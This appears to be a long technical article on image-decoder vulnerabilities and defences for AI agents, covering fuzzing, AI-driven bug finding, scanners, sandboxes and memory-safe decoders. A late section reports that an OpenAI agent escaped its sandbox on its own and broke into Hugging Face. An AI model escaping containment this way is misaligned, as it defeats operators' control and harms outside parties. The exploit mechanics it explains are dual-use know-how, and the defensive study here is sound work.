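The results also go out of date. In the four years after Groß tested ImageIO, Apple added support for the KTX2 texture format and replaced OpenEXR with its own closed-source code (r00tkitsmm, 2024).

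### Why years of fuzzing missed the libwebp flaw

OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, had tested libwebp for years before the 2023 attack. Isosceles checked the service's coverage records and found that the tests had run the code for lossless images extensively. The tests therefore reached the vulnerable code but didn't include an input that triggered the flaw.

To trigger the flaw, a file needs four valid code tables, each of the largest possible size, followed by a fifth that is invalid in a specific way. Random changes almost never produce this, because a wrong bit at any stage makes the decoder reject the image before the flaw is triggered. As with the four-byte marker, the fuzzer can't detect that a file is nearly correct, since a slightly larger table mostly runs the same code as a smaller one.

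After the attack, Google released a fuzzer specifically for these tables. Isosceles ran it for a while without finding the flaw. Even with Google's fix to study, Isosceles needed about three full days and a collaborator's tool to build a file that triggered the error. Isosceles suspects that the original discoverer found it by reading the code.

Fuzzing can also fail for simpler reasons. It missed the exploited FreeType flaw, which involved PNG images inside fonts, because the test program didn't call the library the way real applications did. Isosceles thinks updating the test program would have been enough to find the flaw. Galloway (2024) describes an integer overflow in dav1d, a widely used AV1 video decoder, that occurs only when the decoder uses several threads, so single-threaded fuzzing could not find it.

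### AI models that read the code

A language model can instead search for flaws by reading the source code and looking for values the programmer didn't expect. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats.

H.264 divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg records in a table which slice each small square of the frame belongs to. In this table, 65,535 means "no slice". Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but FFmpeg didn't limit the number, so a crafted video could have enough for a real slice to be numbered 65,535. The decoder then treated an empty place outside the picture as part of that slice and wrote outside its allocated memory. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because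 it allows a write of only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit.

According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The error occurs only with one particular number out of 65,536, so running the line is a weak test for it.

To find flaws like this, Anthropic's team gave the model a project's source code in a container with no internet access and asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain bugs. The model could run the program to test its ideas. Another copy then reviewed each report and discarded the trivial ones.

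The security company depthfirst ran its own AI agent on FFmpeg after Google and Anthropic had done so. Its *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg* says that several of the flaws had been there for 15 to 20 years, and The Next Web dates the oldest to 2003. Google's AI system Big Sleep had reported 20 flaws in 2025, some in FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. Google told TechCrunch, which Slashdot quotes, that the AI found and reproduced each flaw without help and that a human expert then checked it.

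| Search | Result | Published cost | How the flaws were confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Sleep, 2025 | 20 flaws in several projects | None | The AI reproduced them and an expert checked them |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The H.264 flaw and several others in FFmpeg | About $10,000 for several hundred runs | Crashes under AddressSanitizer |
| depthfirst, 2026 | 21 flaws in FFmpeg | About $1,000 | An input that reproduced each flaw |

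depthfirst's cost works out at about $48 per flaw. That doesn't show that its agent is ten times as efficient as Anthropic's model, because Anthropic gave no total for FFmpeg and the two searches found different things. depthfirst also sells the agent.

Another company, AISLE, reported 21 valid findings in FFmpeg, six of which received CVEs (AISLE). Most of the six high or critical flaws it lists separately are in code for network streaming and writing files, which a crafted picture wouldn't normally reach (AISLE).

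AI searches have also found flaws in image libraries. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-T44WA684 · ImageMagick* (2026) describes a heap overflow in the decoder for MVG, ImageMagick's drawing format. The developers received the report on 5 April 2026 and released a patch nine days later. Claude's best-known contribution involving libheif was finding the fix that Discourse's software lacked.

Fuzzers are still useful alongside AI. For example, a malformed audio stream generated by a fuzzer triggers an overflow that Claude reported in an FFmpeg audio decoder, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*.

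Some of the bugs that scanning finds are in code that hardly anyone uses. In October 2025, a Big Sleep report about FFmpeg's decoder for the video in a 1995 *Star Wars* game became the subject of a public dispute, according to It's FOSS. FFmpeg's developers have reason to find such reports tiresome, but an attacker can still choose that decoder if a server's copy of FFmpeg includes it. Operators can prevent this by leaving the decoder out.

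### How many AI findings are false alarms?

The false positive rate depends heavily on the checking method. Carlini and colleagues had no false positives among the FFmpeg memory errors they tested with AddressSanitizer, because the tool either stops the program at a bad memory access or doesn't.

The figures for all of Anthropic's open-source findings are harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's dashboard, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 94.2%, leaving 367 unconfirmed. But *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that "confirmed" includes bugs that the developers don't intend to fix and duplicates of known flaws. The firms had not reviewed another 31,590 candidates. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample and the rate may be different for the rest.

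Scanning identifies real flaws more reliably than it rates their severity. As of May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. VulnCheck also found that developers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

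When an AI reports a flaw without a working test file, the code is worth checking, but the report doesn't show that an attacker can reach the flaw. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the code is safe. depthfirst found 21 flaws in code that Google and Anthropic had already searched.

### Listing what is installed

Operators usually run a scanner rather than search for new flaws themselves. The scanner makes an inventory of their software, called a software bill of materials, and compares it with databases of published flaws. If a database lists Pillow versions before 10.0.1 as vulnerable and the inventory contains Pillow 10.0.0, the scanner raises an alert.

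The inventory depends on where the scanner looks. Discourse, the forum program that Hacktron attacked, is written in Ruby, and its developers keep a list of the Ruby packages it needs. That list leaves out ImageMagick, which is a separate program, and the libheif library that ImageMagick loads. Different scans of the same server would therefore find different things:

| What the scanner reads | What it can find |
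| --- | --- |
| Discourse's list of Ruby packages | FastImage and other Ruby packages, but not libheif |
| Debian's package records in the finished container | ImageMagick and libheif, with their versions |
| The program files themselves | Also copies inside other packages, if the scanner recognises them |

In the Julia programming language, libheif is its own package, so a Julia security advisory can cover it and a scan of a project's full package list can find it. In a Next.js project, the list may include sharp but not the libheif inside it.

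Even with a complete inventory, a scan finds only flaws that have been recorded. The libheif overflow that Hacktron used apparently had no CVE number, and Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026052069* lists another libheif integer overflow from May 2026 without one. By July, a scan of Debian's packages could have flagged the forum's libheif for other published flaws. But Debian's update didn't arrive until August, so an alert would have helped only if the operator was willing to disable HEIC files or install a newer version from elsewhere.

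The record must also name the right product, which was a problem with libwebp because Google's notice named Chrome. Databases often deal with this by adding a separate entry for each package that contains a copy of the library. GitLab has one for a Rust package called webp, last updated in July 2025, nearly two years after the flaw became public. Scanners won't flag a bundled copy that has no entry.

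Backports cause the opposite error. Suppose a library's developers fix a flaw in version 2.0, and a distribution copies the fix into version 1.4. A scanner that checks only whether the version is earlier than 2.0 will keep raising false alarms about 1.4. This happened with libwebp too. A package collection stored Google's correction, *Fix OOB write in BuildHuffmanTable* (Rabaud, 2023), as a separate patch file to apply when building the library. The version number alone doesn't show whether a build includes that patch.

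A scanner can avoid most of these false alarms by using the distribution's own records, which list the packages with backported fixes. Those records also need human judgement. *Bug 2496820* (Balasubramanian, 2026), a Fedora report that Red Hat's security team opened on a ClamAV flaw in July 2026, notes that such reports are a best effort and that maintainers must work out whether the flaw affects their package. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-32740*, on a libheif overflow, adds that severity can depend on a product's version and how its makers built it, so the company's rating may differ from NVD's.

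For an agent, the most useful software inventory covers the finished container image, including the libraries bundled inside Python packages. A match with a known vulnerability shows the operator where to look first. The operator then has to check whether an untrusted file can reach the vulnerable decoder.

### Checking files as they arrive

The simplest file scan is a format check. Groß found that Apple's test for JPEG checked only the first three bytes, which is enough to choose a decoder but doesn't show whether the rest of the file is safe. LevelBlue describes JPEGs that contained hidden PHP code, a risk on servers that might run it, and notes that many filters let JPEGs through without much scrutiny. A format check is still worthwhile because it keeps files away from decoders that the service doesn't need.

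Antivirus software looks for signatures, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file or a run of bytes that appears in it. Signatures work well against files that many people receive, but they're much weaker against spyware exploits, because attackers send these to few people and the researchers who catch them seldom publish samples. An attacker can also avoid a fingerprint match by changing a single byte of the file.

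ELEGANTBOUNCER, an open-source scanner, looks instead for the contradictions that an exploit needs. Its developer, msuiche, in *ELEGANTBOUNCER*, explains how it tests for several known attacks:

- For FORCEDENTRY, it looks for symbol counts in a JBIG2 dictionary that make no sense together.
- For the libwebp flaw, it works out how large the code tables would become and flags a total above 2,954 entries. At 4 bytes each, that is 11,816 bytes, exactly the size of the buffer that overflowed in Isosceles's test.
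- For Apple's DNG flaw, it compares the two places where the file records the number of channels.
- For Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones, it looks for undocumented instructions in fonts.

msuiche had no samples of the original attacks. Magnet Forensics' *Researching FORCEDENTRY* shows how the first of these tests came about. Its author worked out the flaw from public information, built a PDF that triggered it in Xpdf, and added a check that recognised the result. Because the check looks for the cause of the overflow, it can also catch a file with different spyware inside.

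Such a detector recognises only techniques that its developer understands. msuiche warns that a new kind of exploit would get through, that a creative variation might too, and that an unusual but harmless file could cause a false alarm. There don't seem to be any published error rates. Checks for a technique can also come weeks after it is used in an attack. According to a post on Intruder's page for CVE-2026-84383, msuiche added checks for the libheif attacks on 20 September 2026. That was two days after the CVE appeared, but 57 days after Hacktron took over OpenAI's forum.

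Structural detectors are therefore most useful for finding past attacks. An operator or investigator who has kept old files can scan them again after researchers explain an attack. ELEGANTBOUNCER was designed partly for this and can search the message attachments in an iPhone backup.

### Re-encoding without recognising the attack

A service can also re-encode a file without checking whether it is malicious, by saving its plain pixels as a new file. As with a screenshot, a trusted encoder writes the new file's structure, so re-encoding should remove even an exploit for a flaw nobody has discovered yet, which none of the other file checks can do.

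Groß suggested a version of this for messaging apps. The receiving phone would accept only a few common formats, and the sender's app would convert images in other formats before sending them, so users could still share them. An attacker could skip the conversion, but the receiving phone would reject the file.

On a server that accepts uploads, the converter is still exposed to the original file. Even if an attacker can't take over the converter, it may leak data. The libheif bugs (CVE-2026-47247) turn server memory into pixels, and Rapid7 notes that an attacker could recover the data from the JPEG or PNG the server produces, so re-encoding doesn't remove the leaked data. Starting a new process for each file helps because it keeps other users' pictures out of that memory.

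### When the scanner is the target

File scanners have the same problem as converters, and they often contain more parsers. An antivirus program opens archives, documents and executable files from strangers, usually before anyone has opened them.

In May 2017, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero found CVE-2017-0290 in the malware scanner that Microsoft ships with Windows. Scanning a crafted file could run an attacker's code, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017). The scanner ran without a sandbox as SYSTEM, one of the most powerful accounts in Windows (CVE Find's *CVE-2017-0290*). Windows 8 and 10 enabled it by default. The researchers found the flaw on a Saturday, and Microsoft released an emergency update that Monday.

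ClamAV is an open-source antivirus program common on mail servers. Its security releases in July, August and November 2026 fixed 25 flaws with CVE numbers, counted from the lists in ClamAV (2026). One of the 25 dated back to 2004. Some could only crash or stall the scanner, but others could make it write outside its allocated memory.

ClamAV's reader for 7z archives had contained a flaw since 2009. When the program added up a count from the archive, the total could wrap round to a smaller number, and ClamAV then reserved too little memory. Claude found the flaw by reading the code, without producing a file that triggered it, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8DRZW7VM · cisco-talos/clamav* (2026). Trail of Bits confirmed the flaw and reported it on 9 April 2026. Anthropic dates the patch to 7 May, and it reached users in ClamAV's release of 1 July. An attacker could use the flaw to crash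 the scanner and possibly do more, according to the official description in OSV's *CVE-2026-20215* (2026).

ClamAV also bundled an old copy of UnRAR, a program for unpacking RAR archives. That copy had a flaw with a CVE number from 2025, but ClamAV adopted the fix only in August 2026, after an outside researcher pointed out that the flaw affected ClamAV.

Thorough scan settings can increase the risk. BeyondMachines' *ClamAV releases updates patching multiple flaws, at least one critical* describes an overflow in ClamAV's PDF parser that affected only installations with high limits on how much to scan, which an operator might set to avoid missing anything.

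Most of ClamAV's 2026 flaws were in code for archives, office documents and Windows programs. A service that accepts only JPEG and PNG can reject other files based on their first bytes before the antivirus scans them. If an agent accepts documents and archives, antivirus software may catch ordinary malware, but it should run with as few permissions as a decoder has.

### Why repeated crashes matter

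Attackers often crash the program they are attacking. An exploit may fail because it arranged memory badly or guessed an address wrongly, and some attacks use crashes to learn about the target. Groß describes how an attacker can do this by sending a messaging app a file that makes it use a guessed address. The app sends a delivery receipt only if it doesn't crash. After a crash, it restarts and accepts another message.

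Each attempt therefore gives the attacker a yes-or-no answer. In the best case, every answer halves the number of possible positions, so 28 answers would be enough to find the right one among the 268 million that Linux's usual ASLR allows. This works only if some memory stays in the same place after a restart, which was true of Apple's systems at the time. An AI service can give similar answers through its replies and error messages.

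Honest users also send damaged pictures, so a single crash is weak evidence of an attack. Twenty crashes in an hour from one account, all in the same decoder, are much harder to explain as accidents. The operator can then block that account, switch off the format and stop the decoder from restarting automatically. A limit on restarts helps even if nobody has read the alert yet.

The alarm is valuable because it works against zero-days, which no database or signature covers. But an attacker who practised on an identical server may need only one attempt, and out-of-bounds reads that leak memory into a thumbnail may never cause a crash.

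To learn more from a crash, the operator has to keep the file that caused it. A programmer can decode the file again on an isolated machine with AddressSanitizer, which shows whether the decoder accessed memory outside its bounds and where. If it did, the developers have a test case for a fix, and the operator knows which other servers to check.

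## How far does a sandbox contain a compromised decoder?

Patching and scanning both miss some flaws, so an operator should also plan for an image that takes over a decoder. A sandbox limits what a process can read, write and contact, even after an attacker controls that process. An operator can judge a sandbox by assuming the decoder is already compromised and listing what it can still reach.

Image decoders are well suited to sandboxing because they only have to read one file, use some memory and output the pixels. They don't need access to the internet, passwords or any other files. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* that an attacker who controls a well-isolated image library can at worst change how images look. Isolating a browser's JavaScript engine the same way would achieve much less, because an attacker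 who controls the engine already controls the web application.

### What the attacker has to break next

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to reach anything outside its own memory, such as a file or a network connection. Each request to the kernel is a system call. Most sandboxes limit which calls a program can make or change what handles them.

| Mechanism | What surrounds the decoder | What the attacker has to break next |
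| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate process with filtered system calls | The kernel, which refuses most of its requests | The kernel, or a service or driver that the process may still use |
| Container | A private view of files and network, on the host's kernel | The same kernel, usually with more calls to choose from |
| gVisor | A program that stands in for the kernel | That program, then the filter around it |
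| Small virtual machine | A kernel of its own and a few imitation devices | The program that runs the virtual machine |
| WebAssembly isolation of one library | Limits on memory and jumps, built in by the compiler | Those limits, or the code that uses the library's results |

A decoder's system call filter can be very strict because decoding needs only a few kinds of call. Containers are usually more permissive, since they have to run ordinary programs. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a paper on running agents in small virtual machines, notes that containers also share one kernel, so a kernel flaw that affects one affects them all.

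gVisor is an open-source sandbox from Google that handles system calls in an ordinary program. An attacker who takes over that program still faces a restricted set of calls, according to gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023). A small virtual machine gives the decoder a whole kernel to itself, so breaking that kernel gains the attacker only the inside of the machine. Amazon runs its customers' code this way with Firecracker, which imitates very few devices and so offers an intruder little to attack.

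RLBox, which Firefox uses, isolates a single library inside the program that needs it. Firefox's build process translates the library into WebAssembly, a restricted form of code, and then into ordinary machine code. According to Mozilla, this code can't jump to unexpected parts of the program or touch memory outside its own region. With Firefox 95, Mozilla announced this protection for five modules that handle fonts, spelling, audio files and XML. None of them decodes images. Mozilla says some components are unsuited to this method because they share too much memory with the rest of the browser or are too sensitive to slowdowns.

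### What isolation costs

Published start-up times differ widely between sources. The figures in this table come from *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021), *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) and Wang and Zheng's comparison in *Sandlock* (2026).

| Mechanism | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docker container | 100 ms | 570 ms | 300 ms |
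| gVisor | 190 ms | 680 ms | 200 ms |
| Firecracker | – | 2,400 ms | 100 ms |
| Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine | Over 600 ms | 1,900 ms | – |

Much of the disagreement over Firecracker's start time comes from timing different parts of the startup process. Firecracker can boot a virtual machine in 125 ms, but *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) measured 700 to 1,300 ms inside production frameworks, which also have to attach the container's files. The 2025 paper timed the whole process until the container was running. The 2025 and 2026 papers also each present a competing sandbox. Wang and Zheng's sandbox, a filtered process called Sandlock, starts in about 6 ms.

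Most of these delays are acceptable for an agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents running in gVisor at a healthcare company, gives a model's response time as 500 to 3,000 ms. If an agent opens 10,000 documents overnight, each in a new sandbox that takes 300 ms to start, start-up adds 50 minutes in total, or less if several sandboxes run in parallel. The operator can also start some sandboxes in advance.

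Memory matters more when many pictures arrive together. In the Firefox experiments, each extra decoding process used about 2.4 MB. *Quark* (2023) measured 184.3 MB for Kata's kernel and virtual machine software. A hundred decoders would therefore need about 240 MB of overhead as separate processes, or about 18 GB if each ran in its own Kata virtual machine.

Once a sandbox is running, gVisor should slow decoding only slightly. In a 2021 account of gVisor at the Chinese company Ant, intercepting a system call took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for an ordinary call (gVisor (2021)). A decoder that made 1,000 calls would take less than a millisecond longer. gVisor's *Production guide* also says that work limited by the processor has little or no overhead, while databases and other programs that constantly read and write data slow down.

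Narayan and colleagues had a harder problem because a browser displays a picture while it is still downloading, so Firefox and the JPEG library call each other repeatedly as rows arrive. An ordinary call takes 0.02 microseconds, but a call to a separate process took 7.4 microseconds with the standard way of waiting for an answer. A simple version with separate processes slowed page loading by 167%. Careful tuning cut the slowdown to 13%, with an 18% rise in peak memory. Isolation within the same process, using an older technique than WebAssembly, slowed loading by only 3% but raised peak memory by 25%. An agent can avoid most of these calls by giving the decoder the complete file at once.

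### A worker that decodes one file

The simplest design for an agent is a worker process that decodes one picture and then disappears. Suppose the model takes pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in red, green and blue. The parent, a program that passes pictures to the model, would do the following:

1. Check the file's length and opening bytes, and parse nothing else.
2. Start a worker with no network, no credentials, a limit of 256 MB of memory and ten seconds to finish.
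3. Send it the file. The worker decodes the picture, shrinks it to fit and fills any empty space with black.
4. Read the raw pixels that come back, and accept exactly 1,024 × 1,024 × 3 = 3,145,728 bytes. A shorter or longer reply counts as a failure.
5. Destroy the worker, whether or not it succeeded.

The parent process chose the dimensions, so it never calculates a buffer size from a number the attacker supplied. Calculating it that way was the mistake behind the invented image with 16,385 rows and most of the real overflows since. Every possible byte is also a valid red, green or blue value, so the reply can't contain an invalid one.

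The worker has to return raw pixels rather than a PNG, because an attacker who controls the worker could write a PNG that exploits the next decoder. If the model's provider expects a PNG, the parent can make one from the pixels.

A 12-megapixel photo takes 48 MB at 4 bytes per pixel, so a 256 MB limit leaves room for working copies. The 50,000 by 50,000 decompression bomb needs 10 GB, and the kernel would stop the worker long before it used that much. The kernel should enforce the limit. Sandlock instead adds up the memory a program asks for, and Wang and Zheng say Linux's built-in limits are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to use up memory.

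Firefox's prototype reused a sandbox for images of the same type from the same website, because creating a new one for each image added too much overhead. An agent usually handles fewer images at a time than a web page does, and it waits much longer for the model than for the decoder.

### What still gets through

A compromised worker can return any picture it likes. This gives the attacker little new, since they could have submitted that picture themselves, and a prompt injection passes through an uncompromised worker just as easily. The new danger is that a person who opens the original file may see a kettle while the model receives an invoice. As with shrunken pictures, any preview or log should show what the model receives.

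A worker can also leak its own memory into the pixels it outputs, as happened with the libheif flaws. A fresh worker holds no other users' pictures, but Linux programs often start a process by copying the parent, and the copy includes any keys in the parent's memory, at the same addresses. The parent should start the worker as a new program with an empty environment, so that the worker inherits no keys and ASLR picks new addresses each time.

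The code that reads the reply may have flaws too. Narayan and colleagues made many such mistakes while isolating Firefox's libraries, and found many of them only after building a tool to detect them. For example, the JPEG library can pass Firefox a number of bytes to skip. If Firefox doesn't check that number, a compromised library can make Firefox access memory outside a buffer. The library can also change a value in shared memory just after Firefox has checked it. For six libraries, the researchers' tool found 100 places where Firefox had to check data from the library. The worker's fixed-length reply needs one check, and if the parent receives its own copy of the data, the worker can't change it after that check.

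Each extra piece of information that the sandbox returns weakens this protection. If the agent also wants the date and location from a photo's metadata, the parent process has to read text and numbers that an attacker may have written. A PDF converter can keep to the simple design by returning one fixed-size image per page, up to a maximum number of pages.

### Where agent products draw the boundary

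Many agents already have a sandbox, but it often covers only the commands the agent runs. Suppose a user gives a coding agent a screenshot, and the agent's control program, which holds its keys, shrinks the image before sending it on. If the control program calls an image library directly, the image is decoded outside the sandbox. However strong the sandbox is, an exploit in the image would then run in the same process that holds the keys.

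NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* recommends sandboxing the code that a model generates, which is sound advice but doesn't contain an image decoder running in the application's own process. NVIDIA's security team found that attackers could bypass the dangerous-code filter in PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code (CVE-2024-12366). The team concluded that only a sandbox for the generated code is reliable, and PandasAI's developers added an option to run that code in a container.

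So the useful question about a product is which process decodes a picture and what that process can reach. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveys the sandboxes available for coding agents, and they fall roughly into three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Examples | What an exploit could reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits from the operating system or a programming language, on the user's computer | The built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build | Whatever the limits allow, or the user's whole account if the decoding happens outside them |
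| The whole agent in a small virtual machine on the user's computer | SideKernel, Docker Sandboxes | The project files and any keys inside the machine, but not the rest of the computer |
| A hosted small virtual machine | E2B, Vercel Sandbox | The contents of that machine, or the agent's keys if its control program does the decoding elsewhere |

The descriptions of the built-in sandboxes don't make clear where those products decode images from a conversation, so it's unknown whether the products pass the test. An operator can find out by attaching an image and watching which process loads an image library.

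Running the whole agent in a virtual machine protects the host well, but it keeps the decoder in the same environment as the agent's credentials. PostHog's container had the same weakness. Decoding each file in its own worker process inside the virtual machine would separate the decoder from the credentials.

Some products also limit where an intruder can send data. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime sends a local agent's traffic through a proxy that permits only certain domains, and NVIDIA's OpenShell checks outgoing requests against a policy, according to *Tracekit Box*. An agent usually needs a list of permitted domains because it has to contact its model, but a decoding worker can run without a network. Wang and Zheng apply the same idea to prompt injection by splitting a task into stages, so that the stage that handles untrusted content has no network.

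Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. In Prasakis's online survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran the agents in one. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university, and treats the result as an informal signal.

### Android after Stagefright

When researchers announced the Stagefright flaws in 2015, a single Android process called mediaserver did most of the phone's media work. An attacker who took over its video parser could reach the camera, microphone, Bluetooth and internet, according to Google's *Hardening the media stack* (2016). Android 7 split mediaserver into several processes. The parsers could no longer reach any of these four resources, and a filter limited their system calls.

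Vander Stoep and Zhang (2019), of Google's Android teams, reported that software decoders accounted for about 80% of the serious media flaws in 2018. Android 10 moved these decoders into a tighter sandbox. Google then lowered the severity rating of flaws in them, because taking over a decoder now gave an attacker less.

Project Zero later tested whether control of a media decoder was still useful to an attacker on Google's own Pixel 9 (Google Project Zero (2026)). The phone automatically decoded incoming audio messages to transcribe them, including those in a Dolby format that people rarely send. The researchers needed only two flaws for the whole attack. They exploited one in Dolby's audio decoder, then used another in a video hardware driver to take over the kernel from inside the sandbox.

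The Pixel 9's decoder sandbox was weaker than designed because the process lacked the system-call filter that Android's public code includes. Google Project Zero (2026) estimates that the filter would have added at least a month to the researchers' work. Without it, they spent about eight person-weeks on the decoder exploit and three on a basic exploit for the driver. Nobody had noticed that the filter was missing, so the researchers recommend checking such protections at every release.

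The sandbox also slowed the repair. Android rated the Dolby flaw only "Moderate" because the decoder ran in a sandbox. Google at first rated the driver flaw "Moderate" too, apparently because an attacker had to get into a process like the decoder's before reaching it. In each case, the raters assumed that the other barrier would hold. Samsung was the first phone maker to fix the decoder, 139 days after the flaw was reported to Dolby, and Google fixed it on Pixel phones 54 days later. Android will now rate decoder flaws of this kind "Critical".

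The Pixel 10 has a new driver in place of that one, but the decoder's sandbox could reach it too. Two researchers found a serious flaw in the new driver within two hours, and writing the exploit took less than a day, according to Google Project Zero (2026). Google fixed this flaw in 71 days. Both attacks were demonstrations, but Google has detected attackers using 16 other Android driver flaws since 2023. A decoding worker on a server should therefore have no access to graphics or video hardware unless it needs the speed.

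### BlastDoor and the routes around it

Apple introduced BlastDoor in iOS 14 to handle almost all the untrusted data in iMessages. Groß studied it for about a week and found a design much like the one-file worker's. A separate process downloaded attachments, so BlastDoor needed no network access. It had almost no access to files and none to hardware drivers, and could communicate with only a handful of system services. Apple wrote most of it in a memory-safe language, though it still called some older parsers. There was also a system-call filter, but Apple hadn't yet switched it on in January 2021.

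iOS 14 also made repeated attempts slow. After each crash, the phone waits twice as long before restarting the service, up to about 20 minutes. An attack that used crashes to work out memory addresses would have taken several hours instead of a few minutes. The phone also moves its system libraries to a new position after a suspicious crash, so the attacker's earlier answers become useless.

FORCEDENTRY avoided BlastDoor because the step that made GIFs loop ran in an older process with a weaker sandbox. The attackers then left that sandbox without using a memory error, so ASLR and similar defences had no effect on the escape. Beer and Groß explain that the process could send requests to the service that manages the phone's mobile connection, and that this service accepted far more kinds of data than it needed. The attackers hid a small program in an ordinary-looking request, and the service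 ran it with its own, greater permissions. A sandbox's protection is therefore limited by the security of the services that a process inside it can reach.

BLASTPASS got its name because people thought it had bypassed BlastDoor too. Beer found that in the samples, the phone decoded the pictures inside BlastDoor and the attackers took control there. By then, the sandbox allowed some access to graphics drivers that it had blocked two years earlier, possibly because Apple had moved more picture decoding into BlastDoor in the meantime. The attackers encrypted their next stage, so outsiders haven't seen it, but Beer thinks it very likely contained a sandbox escape.

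To get the key for that stage, the attackers' code stayed in BlastDoor, took over its work, and read each new iMessage until one contained the key. In a worker that exits after handling a single file, the code could not have read later messages.

Crash logs from two phones that attackers targeted in November 2023 strongly suggest that the Messages app itself could also decode the same kind of picture outside the BlastDoor sandbox, which would have given attackers a second way to reach the flaw. Beer concludes that isolating processes adds steps to an attack but doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of code that a stranger can reach. Similarly, an isolated worker process on the inference server doesn't protect a thumbnailer that opens the original image.

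Still, BlastDoor seems to have forced attackers to change their methods. Citizen Lab believed an earlier iMessage exploit, used against journalists in 2020, didn't work on iOS 14. Later attackers had to find a forgotten process in one case and probably an extra flaw in the other, which takes time and money.

### Flaws in agents' own sandboxes

Agent sandboxes are much newer, and researchers have begun to find flaws in them. On 28 April 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) described one in the part of Codex that runs JavaScript. If a user asked Codex to work on a repository that contained malicious JavaScript, the script could escape the sandbox and run with the user's permissions.

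The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software makers, had told OpenAI about the flaw 63 days earlier. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour but ruled it outside its reward programme and said the flaw wasn't in the default version of the product, which may mean few users were exposed. The advisory listed no fix and suggested only that people restrict their use of Codex.

An agent may also escape a sandbox on its own. Prasakis describes an OpenAI agent that found and combined several flaws, left its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Nobody had intended this. The agent could keep trying different approaches from inside the sandbox, whereas code in a one-file worker has ten seconds, no network access and nothing to run except what arrived in the image.

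## Would decoders in memory-safe languages end the problem?

A memory-safe language prevents bad memory writes, whereas a sandbox only limits what an attacker gains from them. Safe decoders would probably have blocked the JBIG2, libwebp, DNG and libheif exploits. But most agents still decode images with C and C++ libraries, and some attacks don't need a memory error.

### How Rust and Wuffs stop a bad write

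In the hypothetical image with 16,385 rows, the size calculation wraps around and the program reserves room for only one row. Most new memory-safe decoders are written in Rust, which tracks the length of each block of memory and checks positions against it while the program runs. The first row fills bytes 0 to 262,143, so when the decoder tries to write byte 262,144, the check fails and Rust stops the program before writing it.

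By default, a release build of a Rust program still lets the 32-bit multiplication wrap, so the computed buffer size is as wrong as in C, but the program crashes instead of letting the attacker overwrite memory. The crash may still take a server offline unless the server catches the error or decodes images in a separate process.

Wuffs, a small language that Nigel Tao created for decoding untrusted files, moves the checks to compile time. Its compiler rejects any line that it can't prove safe. If a palette has 256 entries and the index is a single byte, the index can't exceed 255, so the compiler accepts the lookup. If the palette has only 16 entries, the programmer has to add a check for indexes above 15 and decide how the decoder handles them, normally by reporting an error. The compiler also rejects arithmetic that might wrap round, so the faulty size calculation wouldn't compile.

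Wuffs code can't reserve memory itself. The program that calls it supplies the memory and states its length, and Wuffs relies on that length. That program is often written in C or C++, so a mistake in it can still cause an overflow.

### What browsers and desktops now use

Shnatsel (2026), in *Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium*, reports that Chromium has used a Rust decoder for PNGs by default since version 139, released in August 2025. The change covers computers and phones. According to its documentation, *PNG Decoder/Encoder*, the decoder contains no unsafe code, meaning code in which the programmer has switched off some of Rust's checks. Google has also replaced Chromium's parsers for web fonts and JSON, a common data format, with Rust ones.

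That protects one part of a browser. PostHog's outdated browser was Chromium 139, and Jaiswal took it over through its JavaScript engine.

A browser maker can insist on safe code before adding a decoder, as Mozilla did with JPEG XL, a newer image format. Firefox had experimental support from 2021, but Mozilla's *Intent to Ship* describes concern about adding 100,000 lines of multithreaded C++. Mozilla told the format's developers at Google that it would ship a Rust decoder if it was good enough, and they wrote jxl-rs. Chrome 155 included it in October 2026. Chrome for Developers' *Shipping JPEG XL in Chrome* reports that fuzzing and AI review have found no memory-safety flaws in any version so far. That is encouraging, but few attackers will have studied such a new decoder.

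*Intent to ship* (Nikkel, 2026) announced that Firefox would enable JPEG XL in version 157, also with jxl-rs. *JPEG XL vs AVIF for web use-cases* (Archibald, 2026) reports that the format was in all major browsers by mid-October. Safari, which has supported it since 2023, uses the C++ library libjxl, so one browser can decode a file with a memory-safe decoder while another decodes the same file with an unsafe one.

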